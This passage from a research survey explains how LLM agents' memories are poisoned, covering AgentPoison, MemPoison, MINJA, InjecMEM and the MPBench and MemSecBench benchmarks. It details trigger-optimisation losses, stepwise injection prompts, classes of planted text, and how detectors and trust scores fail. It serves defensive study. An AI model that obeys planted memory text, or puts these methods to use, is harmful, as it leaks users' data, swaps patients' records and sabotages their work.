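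In the health-records tests with the same model and type of retriever, all the retrieved entries were poisoned 96.7% of the time. The agent stated the target action in only 7.7% of those cases, yet 68.9% of all tests ended in the harmful outcome. Retrievals that weren't fully poisoned made up only 3.3% of tests, too few to explain the gap. The 68.9% evidently includes harmful outcomes that the agent reached without stating the target action.

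The evidence for the second goal, staying hidden, is stronger. On requests without the trigger, the agents' accuracy fell by only 0.74 percentage points on average. CPA and AutoDAN generally did more damage to ordinary performance, which would make them easier to notice.

Newer models are still vulnerable. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, ran AgentPoison with four planted entries against agents built on GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using two collections of hospital records. With a standard retriever called DPR and no defence, the attack succeeded end to end in 100% of tests on both collections with GPT-5.4-mini, and in 62.5% and 37.5% with Claude. With another retriever, REALM, the rates were 99% and 23% for GPT-5.4-mini and 60% and 13% for Claude. Success therefore depends heavily on the retriever and the data, even when the attacker's entries are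 already in the store. In Gowda's reproduction, GPT-4o-mini followed the planted text in 20% of cases when it could only write replies, and in 48% when it had tools such as email and file access.

### Which parts of the attack matter?

The researchers removed each loss in turn, using GPT-3.5 and a single type of retriever. The two geometric losses, uniqueness and compactness, contributed most to retrieval. Without uniqueness, the retrieval rate fell from 80% to 57% for driving, from 66% to 26% for question answering and from 99% to 66% for health records. Without compactness, the rates for the same three tasks fell to 63%, 39% and 82%.

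Removing the target loss lowered final harm for question answering from 59% to 46% but raised it for health records from 58% to 84%. Requiring coherence slightly reduced the attack's retrieval success on two of the agents but made the requests much less conspicuous. Without that requirement, the perplexity of triggered driving requests rose from 14.8 to 36.6.

Chen and colleagues also emphasise that the attack works with only one planted entry and with a one-token trigger, but they tested these conditions separately. The average retrieval rate was 62% with one planted entry and a four-token trigger, and 79% with 32 planted entries and a one-token trigger. Neither figure measures final harm. If the agent fetches several examples, the 62% figure also can't use the strict retrieval count, because one planted entry can fill only one place.

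An attacker may not know which encoder the victim uses, so Chen and colleagues optimised triggers on each of five open encoders and tried them on the others and on OpenAI's ada-002, which outsiders can query but not inspect. The triggers generally transferred well, particularly between encoders trained in similar ways. The researchers suggest that a region of meaning unusual for one encoder is likely to be unusual for others trained on similar data.

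### Filtering and rephrasing the request

Both defences the study tested examine the user's request rather than the stored entries. A perplexity filter reduced final harm for driving from 57% to 47% but did not help with question answering, where the rate was 61% with the filter and 59% without it. The same filter cut GCG's rate for driving to 5%, because GCG's triggers look like fragments of computer code.

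The second defence rewords the whole request before the agent searches its memory. Final harm was still 50% for the driving agent and 62% for the question-answering agent, and Chen and colleagues describe the attack as resilient based on these two results. The appendix reports results for the third agent, where rewording cut retrieval from 99% to 34% and final harm from 58% to 17%.

The wording of the triggers may explain the difference. The driving trigger reads like a clumsy reminder to be careful, so a reworded request can keep the trigger's meaning. The health-records trigger is two words unrelated to medicine or to each other, and a model that rewords the request would probably drop them. Even inserting three random letters into the driving trigger lowered its retrieval rate from 80% to 47%. Since agents often rephrase requests before they search, an attacker may need a trigger that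 means something in context.

The geometry also hides the stored entries from some detectors. Gowda built a detector that checks new entries before storage and flags any that lie unusually close to users' queries. When Gowda calibrated it on ordinary queries, it caught none of the AgentPoison entries, because they don't lie close to those queries. It caught them all after calibration on queries containing the trigger, but a defender rarely knows the trigger in advance.

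### Who supplies the trigger?

AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can write entries into the store, inspect an encoder identical or similar to the victim's, and get the trigger into the victim's request. Write access is plausible when a store draws on pages that anyone can edit or when an outside company hosts it. It is less plausible for a private memory, though Dong and colleagues later showed that ordinary queries can be enough to plant entries.

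The third assumption gets less attention but may be the hardest to meet, because nobody types an optimised string by accident. Gowda notes that the attacker would need to control the interface that requests pass through, or use a prompt injection to add the phrase.

Other attacks ease the problem by using different kinds of triggers. In *Phantom* (2024), a backdoor attack on RAG, the trigger is something people type anyway, such as the name of the basketball player LeBron James. The system retrieves the poisoned document only for questions that mention him. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, describes two variants that put the trigger in the instruction prompt that accompanies a question. A user who adopts such a prompt would supply the trigger every time without noticing. *MemVenom* (2026) applies the idea of a compact, separate cluster to agents that browse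 the web by looking at screenshots. Its trigger is a visual mark on the page, so the user doesn't have to type anything. The benchmark *MemPoison* (2026) includes cases in which a natural situation, rather than a special phrase, activates the poison.

### When the system rewrites what it stores

AgentPoison also relies on the store keeping each planted entry exactly as the attacker wrote it, which many agent memories don't do. Gowda repeated the attack on Mem0, a memory system that uses a language model to reword entries before storing them, and retrieval fell from 100% to zero.

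Wang, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed the MemPoison attack, which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, to survive this step. In *MemPoison*, they identify three ways in which memory systems break earlier attacks. The system may discard the trigger as noise because it is unrelated to the surrounding text. It may store the trigger separately from the rest of the planted text, so that the trigger retrieves only itself. Or it may reword the trigger, so that later requests no longer match it closely.

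To keep the trigger and the false information from being split up or discarded, the attack uses a language model to write a sentence in which the two depend on each other. The paper calls this a semantic relational bridge. For example, a trigger that looks like a place name might become the place where some rule applies. A system that extracts facts from the sentence is then more likely to keep both parts together, because neither makes sense alone.

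To prevent rewording, the search makes the trigger look like the name of a person, place or organisation, since models that summarise text tend to copy names exactly. Write T(t, s) for the sentence that joins trigger t to a text s. Another model, trained to recognise names, estimates the probability that each token w of the trigger belongs to a chosen type of name c. The loss is

L_ent(t) = −mean over s and w of log p(w is part of a name of type c | T(t, s)).

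The last two losses are close relatives of compactness and uniqueness. With μ for the average vector of the joined sentences, and c_1, …, c_N again for the centres of the clean clusters, they are

L_conc(t) = mean over s of ‖f(T(t, s)) − μ‖²

L_iso(t) = mean over s and n of max(0, δ − ‖f(T(t, s)) − c_n‖).

L_iso falls to zero once the joined sentences are at least a distance δ from every centre, whereas AgentPoison's uniqueness loss keeps rewarding extra distance. At each step, the search uses the gradient of L_ent to shortlist tokens that would look like part of a name, then picks the one with the best weighted sum of L_conc and L_iso. Unlike AgentPoison, this search doesn't use the victim's language model.

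Wang and colleagues tested personal, medical and financial agents, each with 2,000 clean memories, and planted one poisoned memory through a single turn of conversation. They used three memory systems that extract and rewrite text (A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0) and a plain RAG store that keeps text unchanged. They adapted AgentPoison so that it also had to enter through conversation. A third attack used MemPoison's own trigger but simply placed it next to the false information. The table gives the range of end-to-end success rates across the three agents on requests that contained the trigger.

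| Memory system | AgentPoison, adapted | Same trigger, no bridge | MemPoison attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 43–72% | 48–91% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 10–18% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 0% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 0% | 91–95% |

The third column shows how much the bridge contributes. Without the bridge, write success on Mem0 was still around 50%, but triggered requests never retrieved the poisoned memory as the top result. Removing other parts of the attack also reduced its success. When the researchers removed L_conc on Mem0, the poison entered memory almost as often as before, but end-to-end success fell to between 21% and 54%. Without L_ent, end-to-end success fell to between 36% and 68%.

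Triggers of three tokens worked best. A single token didn't dominate the request's vector, and the memory systems more often shortened or reworded triggers of four or five tokens. The attacker therefore has less freedom than with AgentPoison, where nothing rewrites the entry. Once the poison was stored, the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time after 40 rounds of ordinary conversation, during which the system merged, updated or forgot memories.

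### Why some encoders are easier to attack

The MemPoison attack also transferred between many of the eight encoders that Wang and colleagues tried, but some were clearly more vulnerable than others. To find out why, the team measured the similarity of 5,000 random pairs of texts. Some encoders gave high scores even to unrelated texts, because they squeeze most vectors into a narrow cone instead of spreading them in all directions. Encoders with more of this property, called anisotropy, tended to be easier to attack.

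Wang and colleagues suggest that in such a crowded space, a few vectors can be close to many others, so an attacker can more easily build a cluster that attracts every triggered request. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), a study of attacks on search systems, likewise found that encoders with evenly spread vectors were more robust. Choosing such an encoder might help a defender, although both studies report only an association, which other differences between the encoders could partly explain.

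### What the model refuses to write down

Because the MemPoison attack produces fluent sentences, the usual filters work poorly against it. Wang and colleagues applied a perplexity filter to each memory before storage. The strictest threshold reduced the attack's success rate to 40%, but the agent's accuracy on ordinary requests fell to 71% because the filter also threw out useful memories. At a looser threshold, accuracy was 85% and the attack succeeded 87% of the time. When both the memories and the requests were reworded, the attack still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time, depending on which model did the rewording. The same rewording reduced the AgentPoison attack's success rate to zero.

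The choice of model mattered more when Dash and colleagues attacked HERMES, one of the two agent systems they studied, through its normal chat interface. They presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference, then opened a new session and asked medical questions containing the trigger. The attack succeeded end to end in 96% of tests with GPT-4o, 84% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 71% with GPT-5.4, but only 12% with Claude Opus 4.6.

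If HERMES was copying its whole memory into each session, as Dash and colleagues describe, the poison would have been in the context with or without the trigger, so this test reveals little about embedding geometry. It does help show where the attack was resisted. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 answered requests using memories written by a separate memory system, and the attack succeeded 88% of the time. In HERMES, the model also decided what to remember, and it stored the poison in only 20% of attempts. When it did, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time.

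## Can an ordinary user poison an agent just by asking questions?

An ordinary user can poison an agent just by asking questions if the agent saves its users' requests in a memory that they all share. Dong and colleagues showed this with an attack called MINJA (Memory INJection Attack). AgentPoison's attacker writes entries directly into the store, but MINJA's attacker has query-only access and can only send requests and read replies like any other user. Because this attacker can't edit the memory, the agent's replies or other people's requests, they must get the agent to write the poison itself.

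### Getting the agent to write the poison

MINJA exploits experience memory, where an agent stores past requests and the reasoning that followed them to use as worked examples. The paper's main case is EHRAgent, the hospital-records agent that AgentPoison also targeted. The attacker picks a victim term v, here one patient's ID number, and a target term t, another patient's ID number, then tries to make the agent look up patient t whenever someone asks about patient v. A doctor who asks what medication v is taking would then see t's prescriptions.

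Let a_v be an ordinary question about v, and R(a_t) the reasoning and code that would answer the same question about t. The attacker wants the memory to contain the record

(a_v, [b, R(a_t)]).

Here b stands for the bridging steps, which connect the two patients with a short statement, such as a claim that v's data is now under t's number. Without this statement, the record would show a question about one patient followed by a search for another, and a model would have little reason to copy that. The statement has to be general because the attacker doesn't know what people will ask about v. It comes first so that a model that copies it then applies it to the rest of the task.

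The agent wouldn't produce this record from the plain question, so the attacker starts by adding a note, called the indication prompt, made up of several linked statements r_1, …, r_n. In the medical example, the attacker writes that v's data has moved and directs the agent to t's number. The agent treats the note as information about the database, writes the bridging steps, searches for t and saves the exchange.

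That first record isn't very good poison. Its request includes a conspicuous note that no later user will type, which makes it less similar to their questions. The attacker removes the note gradually, a process that the researchers call progressive shortening:

1. Send the question with the whole note, r_1 to r_n.
2. Send it again without the last statement, r_n.
3. Keep removing one statement at a time until only a_v is left.

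At each step, the memory already holds a nearly identical request from the previous step. The agent retrieves that record and copies its reasoning, even though the note now gives less support for it. By the end, the agent's earlier answers are enough to make it give the false answer.

One of the paper's sample records begins with a question about a patient's first measured weight. The question contains none of the note. The agent's response follows, explaining that the patient now has a different number and giving tidy code that fetches the other patient's weight.

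Similarity search finds such records easily because it compares only the requests, and the falsehood is in the answer. A later question about v has the same patient number as the stored request and probably some of the same wording. The attacker repeats the procedure with 15 different questions about the same patient to cover more of what people might ask.

### How often it worked

Dong and colleagues attacked EHRAgent on two databases of real hospital records, swapping patients on MIMIC-III and substituting one drug for another on eICU. They also attacked RAP, an agent that shops on a simulated site with 1.18 million real Amazon products, and diverted requests for one item to another. They built the last agent themselves to answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. When a question contained a chosen word, this agent shifted its answer four letters forward, so that B became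 F.

The researchers tried nine victim–target pairs in each set-up. They mixed the attack queries at random with 50 ordinary requests, then asked 30 new questions containing the victim term. For the question-answering agent, they used 30 ordinary requests and ten new questions.

| Agent and data | Model | Write success | Planted reasoning in later answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
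| EHRAgent, eICU | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

Write success averaged 98.2%, and an average of 76.8% of answers contained the planted reasoning. The researchers measured the second rate after sending all the attack queries, including any that had failed, so there is no need to multiply the two. The second rate includes answers with the planted reasoning whether or not the agent then returned the wrong patient's data.

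Write success varied little, but the later effect ranged from 43% to 77% across individual pairs on MIMIC-III and from 30% to 100% on MMLU. Each MMLU pair had ten test questions, so a single answer moves the result by ten points. The researchers suggest that writing is the easier step, since the agent only has to copy a record of almost the same request. A victim's question is usually less similar to anything in memory.

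The attack did little damage to other requests in the hospital and shopping tests, where average performance fell by less than two percentage points, but performance on MMLU fell by ten points. Only about 3.2 of the five examples that the agent retrieved for these unrelated MMLU questions were clean, so the agent was also retrieving poisoned examples for questions the attack didn't target. When the agent retrieved eight examples instead of five, the loss shrank to 4.4 points.

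Progressive shortening mattered less than its place in the design suggests. In a test with three pairs on eICU, leaving it out lowered write success from 93% to 76%, but the planted reasoning still appeared in 82% of later answers, compared with 88% when it was included. The attack also worked with six different embedding models, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time with DeepSeek-R1 as the question-answering model. When the memory already held poison from an earlier attack on a different pair, success fell from 50% to 30% for one MIMIC-III pair and from 87% to 70% for one eICU pair.

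### Can a filter catch the note?

The indication prompt is the most visible part of the attack. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious queries. They gave it either a general instruction to look for any potential risk or a targeted one that described how the attack files one patient's data under another's number.

| Agent and data | Caught, targeted | Caught, general | False alarms, general |
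|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| RAP, shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question answering | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The researchers conclude that precise detectors don't generalise and general ones raise too many false alarms. This fits three of the four rows, but on eICU the general instruction caught 90% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged 6% of the ordinary ones, which many operators would accept. The study doesn't report how well the attack works once a filter has removed the flagged queries. Since each shortened query relies on the record before it, removing the early ones might make the later ones fail.

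The evidence against the other defences is thinner. The researchers dismiss filtering by embedding because a plot shows poisoned and clean records mixed together. They also argue, without testing either claim, that several attackers could get around per-user query limits by sharing the work, and that letting old memories fade wouldn't help if the attacker struck just before the victim used the agent.

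Later attacks try to do without visible commands, among them *MemIncept*, which spreads its influence over several queries that each look harmless.

### Who shares a memory with strangers?

MINJA works only if the attacker's records reach someone else's agent. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this as their one assumption about the system and give three arguments for it.

Their best argument is that many published agents already pool records from different users, because an agent learns faster from everyone's tasks than from one person's. A hospital is a plausible case, since one doctor's question about lab results can help the agent answer another's. Developers are still moving toward shared memory. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a system called ShareMem, which shares reusable experiences between users but keeps their preferences separate. The paper also calls for consent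 and safeguards in real use. Keeping preferences separate might not stop MINJA, because its poison is a record of how the agent carried out a task and so looks like a reusable experience.

The paper also cites ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as a way for users to share their saved memories. This is a poor example because the setting controls whether OpenAI may use people's content to train its models, and doesn't let one person's assistant retrieve another person's memories.

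Finally, the researchers argue that an attacker could hijack the victim's account even if each user has a separate memory. That may well be easier than breaking into the database, but someone who has taken over an account is no longer an ordinary user and can do plenty of harm without poisoning anything.

Even where the assumption holds, "any user" can be a small group. EHRAgent's users are clinicians, so an attacker would need to be on staff or have a staff login. A public shopping agent whose users share a memory would be far more exposed.

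Operators can also share a memory without letting every record influence every user. Lin and colleagues describe experiments on a related problem, the leaking of private data between users through a shared store. Splitting the store by user, filtering records by owner, and checking ownership after retrieval each blocked the leak. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that labels each stored claim with the people it may apply to, so one user's statements carry no authority over another. The system prevented every MINJA attack from executing in a test on EHRAgent with a shared memory and GPT-4o-mini.

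### What honest records do to the attack

In the original tests, EHRAgent's memory started with four records and the other two agents' memories started empty. The ordinary requests during the attack never mentioned the victim term, so the attacker's records were the only ones about that patient or product.

Dong and colleagues varied the number of ordinary requests, using three pairs per dataset. As the number rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 69% to 31%, and its write success fell from 100% to 82%. On eICU and in the shopping tests, the attack still succeeded at least 82% of the time. The researchers suspect that MIMIC-III questions are so short and alike that clean records about other patients compete with the poisoned ones.

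*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) examined the case the original study left out, in which the memory already holds correct answers about the victim. It used one pair of patients, one test question about the length of the victim's last stay in intensive care, and 50 differently worded notes. Each attack consisted of two queries, and the agent retrieved up to three records.

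When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers put six legitimate records in the memory, two of them about the victim, the success rates fell to 6.67% and zero, respectively.

Sending four attack queries instead of two made no significant difference. Retrieving more records did help the attacker, because it left room for the poison alongside the honest examples:

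| Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

The paper also reports that the "injection success rate" for GPT-4o-mini fell from 100% to 27% when the legitimate records were present. It attributes the fall to the agent being less likely to select the malicious memories, so for this model the rate seems to measure retrieval rather than writing to memory. The rate isn't comparable with the 98.2% in the original study.

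The drop from 62% to under 7% is large, but the re-examination also weakened the attack in other ways. It used two attack queries, while Dong and colleagues used 15 different questions, each shortened over several rounds. In the paper's example, even the shortened query still contains part of the note. The agent also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Leftover text counts heavily against a record on that measure, but may matter less when an encoder compares meanings.

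Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with perhaps millions of records, would be very hard to attack, but their experiment doesn't establish this because it changed both the number of records and their subject. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *MAFIA* that MINJA still succeeded 60% of the time on MIMIC-III with about 5,800 clean records in the store, none of them about the targeted patients. The success rate was only 8% once a language model screened each record before storage. As with planted documents, the size of the store matters less than whether it holds good records on the same subject. A patient with a long history of correctly answered questions is much safer than one nobody has asked about yet.

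### Trusting the wrong memories

Sunil and colleagues also built and tested a two-layer defence. The first layer checks each request for suspicious phrases, uses a language model to assess subtler cases, and scans the agent's code for dangerous operations. The second gives every candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1 and stores only those that score highly. A stored memory's score declines with age, and the agent ignores the memory once its score falls below a threshold.

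They ran 101 poisoned queries against this system twice, using a different model each time as both the agent and its guard. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate memories reached the second layer. Their scores ranged from 0 to 0.4, and the system rejected them all, including the harmless ones, which kept the poison out but left the agent with no memories to learn from.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 151 candidates reached the second layer. The system stored 82 of them, each with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those were poisoned. Filtering at retrieval wouldn't have helped, since the poisoned and clean memories had the same score. Ageing wouldn't separate them either, because it lowers the scores of all memories of the same age equally.

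The defence failed even though part of its trust score came from comparing the agent's answers with the dataset's correct ones, which a real defence wouldn't have. All 54 poisoned entries also contained a heading on the first layer's keyword list, and the paper doesn't explain how they got past that layer. The paper concludes that the score measured the model's confidence rather than the safety of the memory. It recommends checking claims against an outside source, for example by looking up whether a patient's number has changed.

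The experiment is a useful but limited warning about scores of this kind. It covers one threshold and two fairly weak models, and it counts stored entries without measuring how many later answers were wrong.

### One message instead of many

MINJA needs a series of queries for each victim, but *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs only a single interaction. The attacker picks a whole topic, such as health, and a fixed reply for the agent to give whenever anyone asks about it. In the experiments, the reply was a rude refusal to answer.

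The message has two parts, much like a PoisonedRAG text: an anchor that gets it retrieved and a command that produces the reply. The anchor names the topic, gives a few keywords and lists many things people commonly ask about, which places the stored message near the middle of the topic. Tian and colleagues don't tune it to any particular retriever. Their main test system, MemoryOS, sorts past exchanges into topics using both embeddings and keywords, and the anchor is meant to score well on both.

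The command is harder to build because the attacker can't know where it will appear. When the agent retrieves the message, it may sit anywhere in a long prompt among other people's conversations. Tian and colleagues therefore wrote mock prompts of different lengths and searched for a string that works in many positions. Let C_{i,p}(c) be mock prompt i with the command c inserted at position p, and y the attacker's chosen reply. The search looks for the c that minimises

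L(c) = mean over i and p of −log P(y | C_{i,p}(c)),

where P is the probability that the agent's language model gives to the reply. It uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens, as the search for AgentPoison's trigger does, and the result looks like gibberish.

They planted one message for each of 19 topics in a memory already full of other conversations, and used the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as the agent. The agent retrieved the message for 46.5% of questions on the topic, and the attack succeeded in 76.6% of those cases, so the overall success rate was 35.6%. Ordinary injected commands and strings optimised for only one prompt never worked.

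The 46.5% is an average over time. The agent retrieved the message for 61% of first questions on the topic, 43% of the first ten and 35% of the first fifty, as newer exchanges on the same subject accumulated. An ordinary paragraph about the topic was retrieved almost as often at first, at 58%, but its rate fell to 9% over fifty questions, so the anchor's broad coverage mainly helps the poison keep being retrieved. On MemGPT, another memory system, the end-to-end rate was 18%.

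This attacker needs to send only one message, but also needs the model's parameters to compute the gradients. A command optimised for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model worked almost as well on a fine-tuned copy of it, but never worked on the 3- or 14-billion-parameter versions. Optimising on two sizes at once raised the success rate on those versions to 37% and 64% when the command was retrieved. A command optimised on Qwen and Mistral models failed completely on Llama, but joining separate commands for all three worked on each of them. Tian and colleagues didn't test closed models such as GPT or Claude, so their results apply mainly to agents built on models that anyone can download.

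Three detectors that screened messages at retrieval only reduced the end-to-end rate from 36% to between 27% and 30%, though the gibberish ought to be easy to spot. One detector was a very small language model. The other two read at most 512 tokens, so they may have missed part of the command, which comes after the long anchor. A perplexity filter strict enough to stop the attack completely also blocked 72% of harmless exchanges.

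InjecMEM also needs a memory that keeps the original text. Tian and colleagues leave it to future work to address systems that rewrite what they store, and rewording would probably ruin a string that depends on its exact tokens.

Like MINJA, the attack was tested with one person writing to a memory that others use. Tian and colleagues sketch a version that doesn't need a shared memory, in which a compromised tool gives the agent an email containing the message, and the agent saves the message while working for the victim.

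## How does text from a web page or document become a lasting memory?

Text from a web page or document becomes a lasting memory when an agent reads it during a task and then saves some version of it. The attacker never exchanges a message with the agent and, unlike MINJA's attacker, doesn't need an account. Dash and colleagues studied this route with the MPBench benchmark. Their attacker can only put text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email, a file or the output of a tool, and can't see the agent's memory or know which model the agent uses.

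### Four ways into memory

An agent can write to its long-term memory through four channels. They differ in what starts the write and what decides its content. (The system prompt in the second row is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model.)

| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A command to remember something | The command itself |
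| Standing write policy | Any incoming text that seems to fit a rule in the system prompt about what to save | The model's judgement of whether the text fits |
| Compaction | The context reaches a length limit, or the session ends | The summarising prompt and the model's summary |
| Experience into procedure | The agent has finished a new kind of task, recovered from an error or received a correction | The model's judgement that the steps are worth reusing |

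Explicit instructions are risky because a model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, with no firm boundary between instructions and data. The model may obey a command to remember something even when the command came from a web page rather than the user.

Standing policies for saving memories tend to be vague. OpenClaw's policy was to save relevant or important information, which gave the model no reason to reject a false statement that looked relevant and important. The model also can't reliably identify the source of each piece of text in its context, so it may give a stranger's claim as much weight as the user's.

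Compaction condenses a long history into a short record. The prompts that control it rarely include instructions to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. An attacker can also influence when compaction happens, because a long enough document will push the context over its limit while the planted text is still in it.

The fourth channel exists in HERMES but not in OpenClaw. HERMES writes up a completed task as a "skill", a file of procedural memory, and saves it without inspection. When it later revises a skill, it treats any step that ran without an error as sound. Dash and colleagues argue that a planted step would become more firmly embedded with use. That is plausible, but MPBench doesn't measure the effect because it tests only one follow-up session per attack.

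The other three channels also lack a check between the decision to save something and its storage.

Saving a statement can also change what it means. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the example of a supplier's document with a temporary payment procedure, valid until the end of June. The agent stores the payment details as a supplier preference but leaves out the date, and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. Lin and colleagues describe experiments in which stored notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had.

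### Six kinds of planted text

Dash and colleagues divide the attacks on these channels into six classes and label each by how easy its text is to recognise. A strong-signal attack contains recognisable signs, such as a command to remember something, while a weak-signal attack reads like a legitimate fact, policy or record and contains no command.

- **Explicit command insertion (strong-signal)** hides a direct order to remember something in outside text, often worded as a preference of the user.
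- **Conditional command insertion (strong-signal)** asks the agent to save something once the user says "yes", "ok" or "sure". The agent summarises the document and asks an ordinary question, and the user's reply sets off the write.
- **Salience-driven compaction poisoning (strong-signal)** repeats a false claim at least three times in different words, so that the summarising model takes it for something important.
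- **Policy-conformant fact injection (weak-signal)** presents a false fact as routine information. In one example, a network manual describes re-entering passwords on a certain website as standard procedure. The site belongs to the attacker.
- **False precedent insertion (weak-signal)** supplies a made-up record of a task that went well, laid out like the agent's own records of past work. One step of the task serves the attacker, such as fetching a settings file from the attacker's server.
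- **Skill-procedure insertion (weak-signal)** leads the agent through a task with a harmful step in it, so that the step ends up in a reusable skill.

The labels are approximate because some of the compaction cases contain explicit commands, while others blend the false claim into the ordinary wording of each section.

### What happened on OpenClaw and HERMES

MPBench contains 3,240 attacks, 600 for each class except skill-procedure insertion, which has 240. In each attack, the agent carries out a task that exposes it to the planted text. A separate language model, acting as judge, then checks the memory store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If either is there, the agent receives a related request in a new session, and the judge checks whether the response reflects the instruction. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B with default settings.

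The table multiplies write success by the share of written entries that affected the later session, which gives the end-to-end rate.

| Attack class | Signal | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | 18.25% × 44.23% ≈ 8% | 42.67% × 86.33% ≈ 37% |
| Conditional command | Strong | 67.89% × 13.79% ≈ 9% | 76.00% × 92.76% ≈ 70% |
| Compaction poisoning | Strong | 45.10% × 11.31% ≈ 5% | 85.17% × 69.86% ≈ 59% |
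| Planted fact | Weak | 8.33% × 5.93% ≈ 0.5% | 64.50% × 42.12% ≈ 27% |
| False precedent | Weak | 31.67% × 11.72% ≈ 4% | 73.33% × 35.45% ≈ 26% |
| Skill procedure | Weak | Not applicable | 58.33% × 61.67% ≈ 36% |

HERMES did worse than OpenClaw in every class. The ratio was largest for planted facts, which succeeded about one time in four on HERMES and one time in 200 on OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to three design choices. HERMES has a more permissive policy on what to save. It compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, a few paragraphs, so an attacker can easily trigger compaction. It also loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw has to search its memory.

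When a conditional command reached memory, it affected 93% of later sessions on HERMES but only 14% on OpenClaw. Both agents ran on the same model, so the third choice probably explains most of the difference.

Dash and colleagues conclude that strong-signal attacks work better on OpenClaw. That is true on average, but OpenClaw stored explicit commands less often than false precedents, and HERMES stored them less often than anything else. A bare order to remember something may look out of place in a document, even to a model that often obeys such orders. The conditional version probably does better because the agent writes the memory after the real user says "yes".

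On HERMES, weak-signal poison reached memory almost as often as strong-signal poison (65% against 68% on average), but it was much less likely to change what the agent did afterwards (46% against 83%). This may be because the agent can act directly on a stored command but has to work out whether a stored fact applies.

### One model and labelled text

Dash and colleagues acknowledge two main limits to these figures. The figures come from a single model. Also, in some kinds of task, including email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark placed the planted text next to the user's request, whereas in real use it would arrive through a tool. The benchmark labeled this text as outside data and included an instruction to treat it as untrusted.

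This arrangement could bias the results in either direction, because the warning should make the agent more careful, but placing the text directly in the context may make the attack easier. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tested whether the format of the material affects the attack. They used OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran both with DeepSeek and Qwen models. They hid a command in the middle of harmless study material and worded it like a request from the user. OpenClaw stored the attacker's rule in 99% of attempts when the material was plain text, 67% when it was a PDF and 55% when it was an image. For Claude Code, the rates were 91%, 62% and 48%. The researchers suggest that the rates are lower for PDFs and images because opening them takes an extra step, in which the system is more likely to mark the content as untrusted.

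Across all three formats, OpenClaw stored the rule in 74% of attempts, compared with 18% for explicit commands in MPBench. The rule later caused a leak of private data in 55.5% of tests on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code. Claude Code stored the rule in only 67% of attempts, which is lower than its leak rate, so the leak tests evidently started with the rule already in memory. If so, the rule was stored and then caused a leak in roughly 41% of attempts on OpenClaw and 55% on Claude Code. OpenClaw's low scores in MPBench therefore don't show that it is safe with other models or other wording.

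The gap between the two agents may not be general either. The MemSecBench tests by Chen and colleagues ran 310 attacks on both agents with three newer models. These are the end-to-end success rates when each agent used its built-in memory:

| Model | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 41% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 60% |

In MPBench, by contrast, the average over the five classes that apply to both agents was about 5% for OpenClaw and 44% for HERMES. The two benchmarks' results aren't directly comparable because their attacks differ. Some MemSecBench attacks reach the agent as direct instructions in a chat, which MPBench rules out. In MemSecBench's worked example, the later request also asks the agent to search its memory. If many of its requests do this, OpenClaw loses one of its main advantages.

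MemSecBench also records where attacks fail. Across 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system, the poison remained in memory in 84.2% of cases. The agent recalled it in 76.1%, let it influence a decision in 53.7%, and caused the intended harm in 50.3%. Attacks failed most often after the agent had recalled the poison, when it had to decide whether to act on it.

### Sleeper memories in documents

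Pulipaka and colleagues made the widest comparison of models. They call the planted entries sleeper memories because they do nothing until a related request comes up. In their tests, the user asks an assistant about a document, such as a news article, a legal filing or some code, and part of the document is written to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. The test set has 700 pairs, each with a document and an attacker's goal. In 500 of them, the attacker wants to influence what the assistant says, for example by inventing a favourite brand, political belief or health condition for the user. In the other 200, the attacker wants the assistant to take actions such as sabotaging work or sending the attacker files.

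The attack uses one template for every document and goal. One language model drafts the template, the researchers test it on a batch of documents, and a second model analyzes the failures. The first model then uses that analysis to improve the template. The attacker can also reword the false memory to bring its embedding closer to those of likely future questions.

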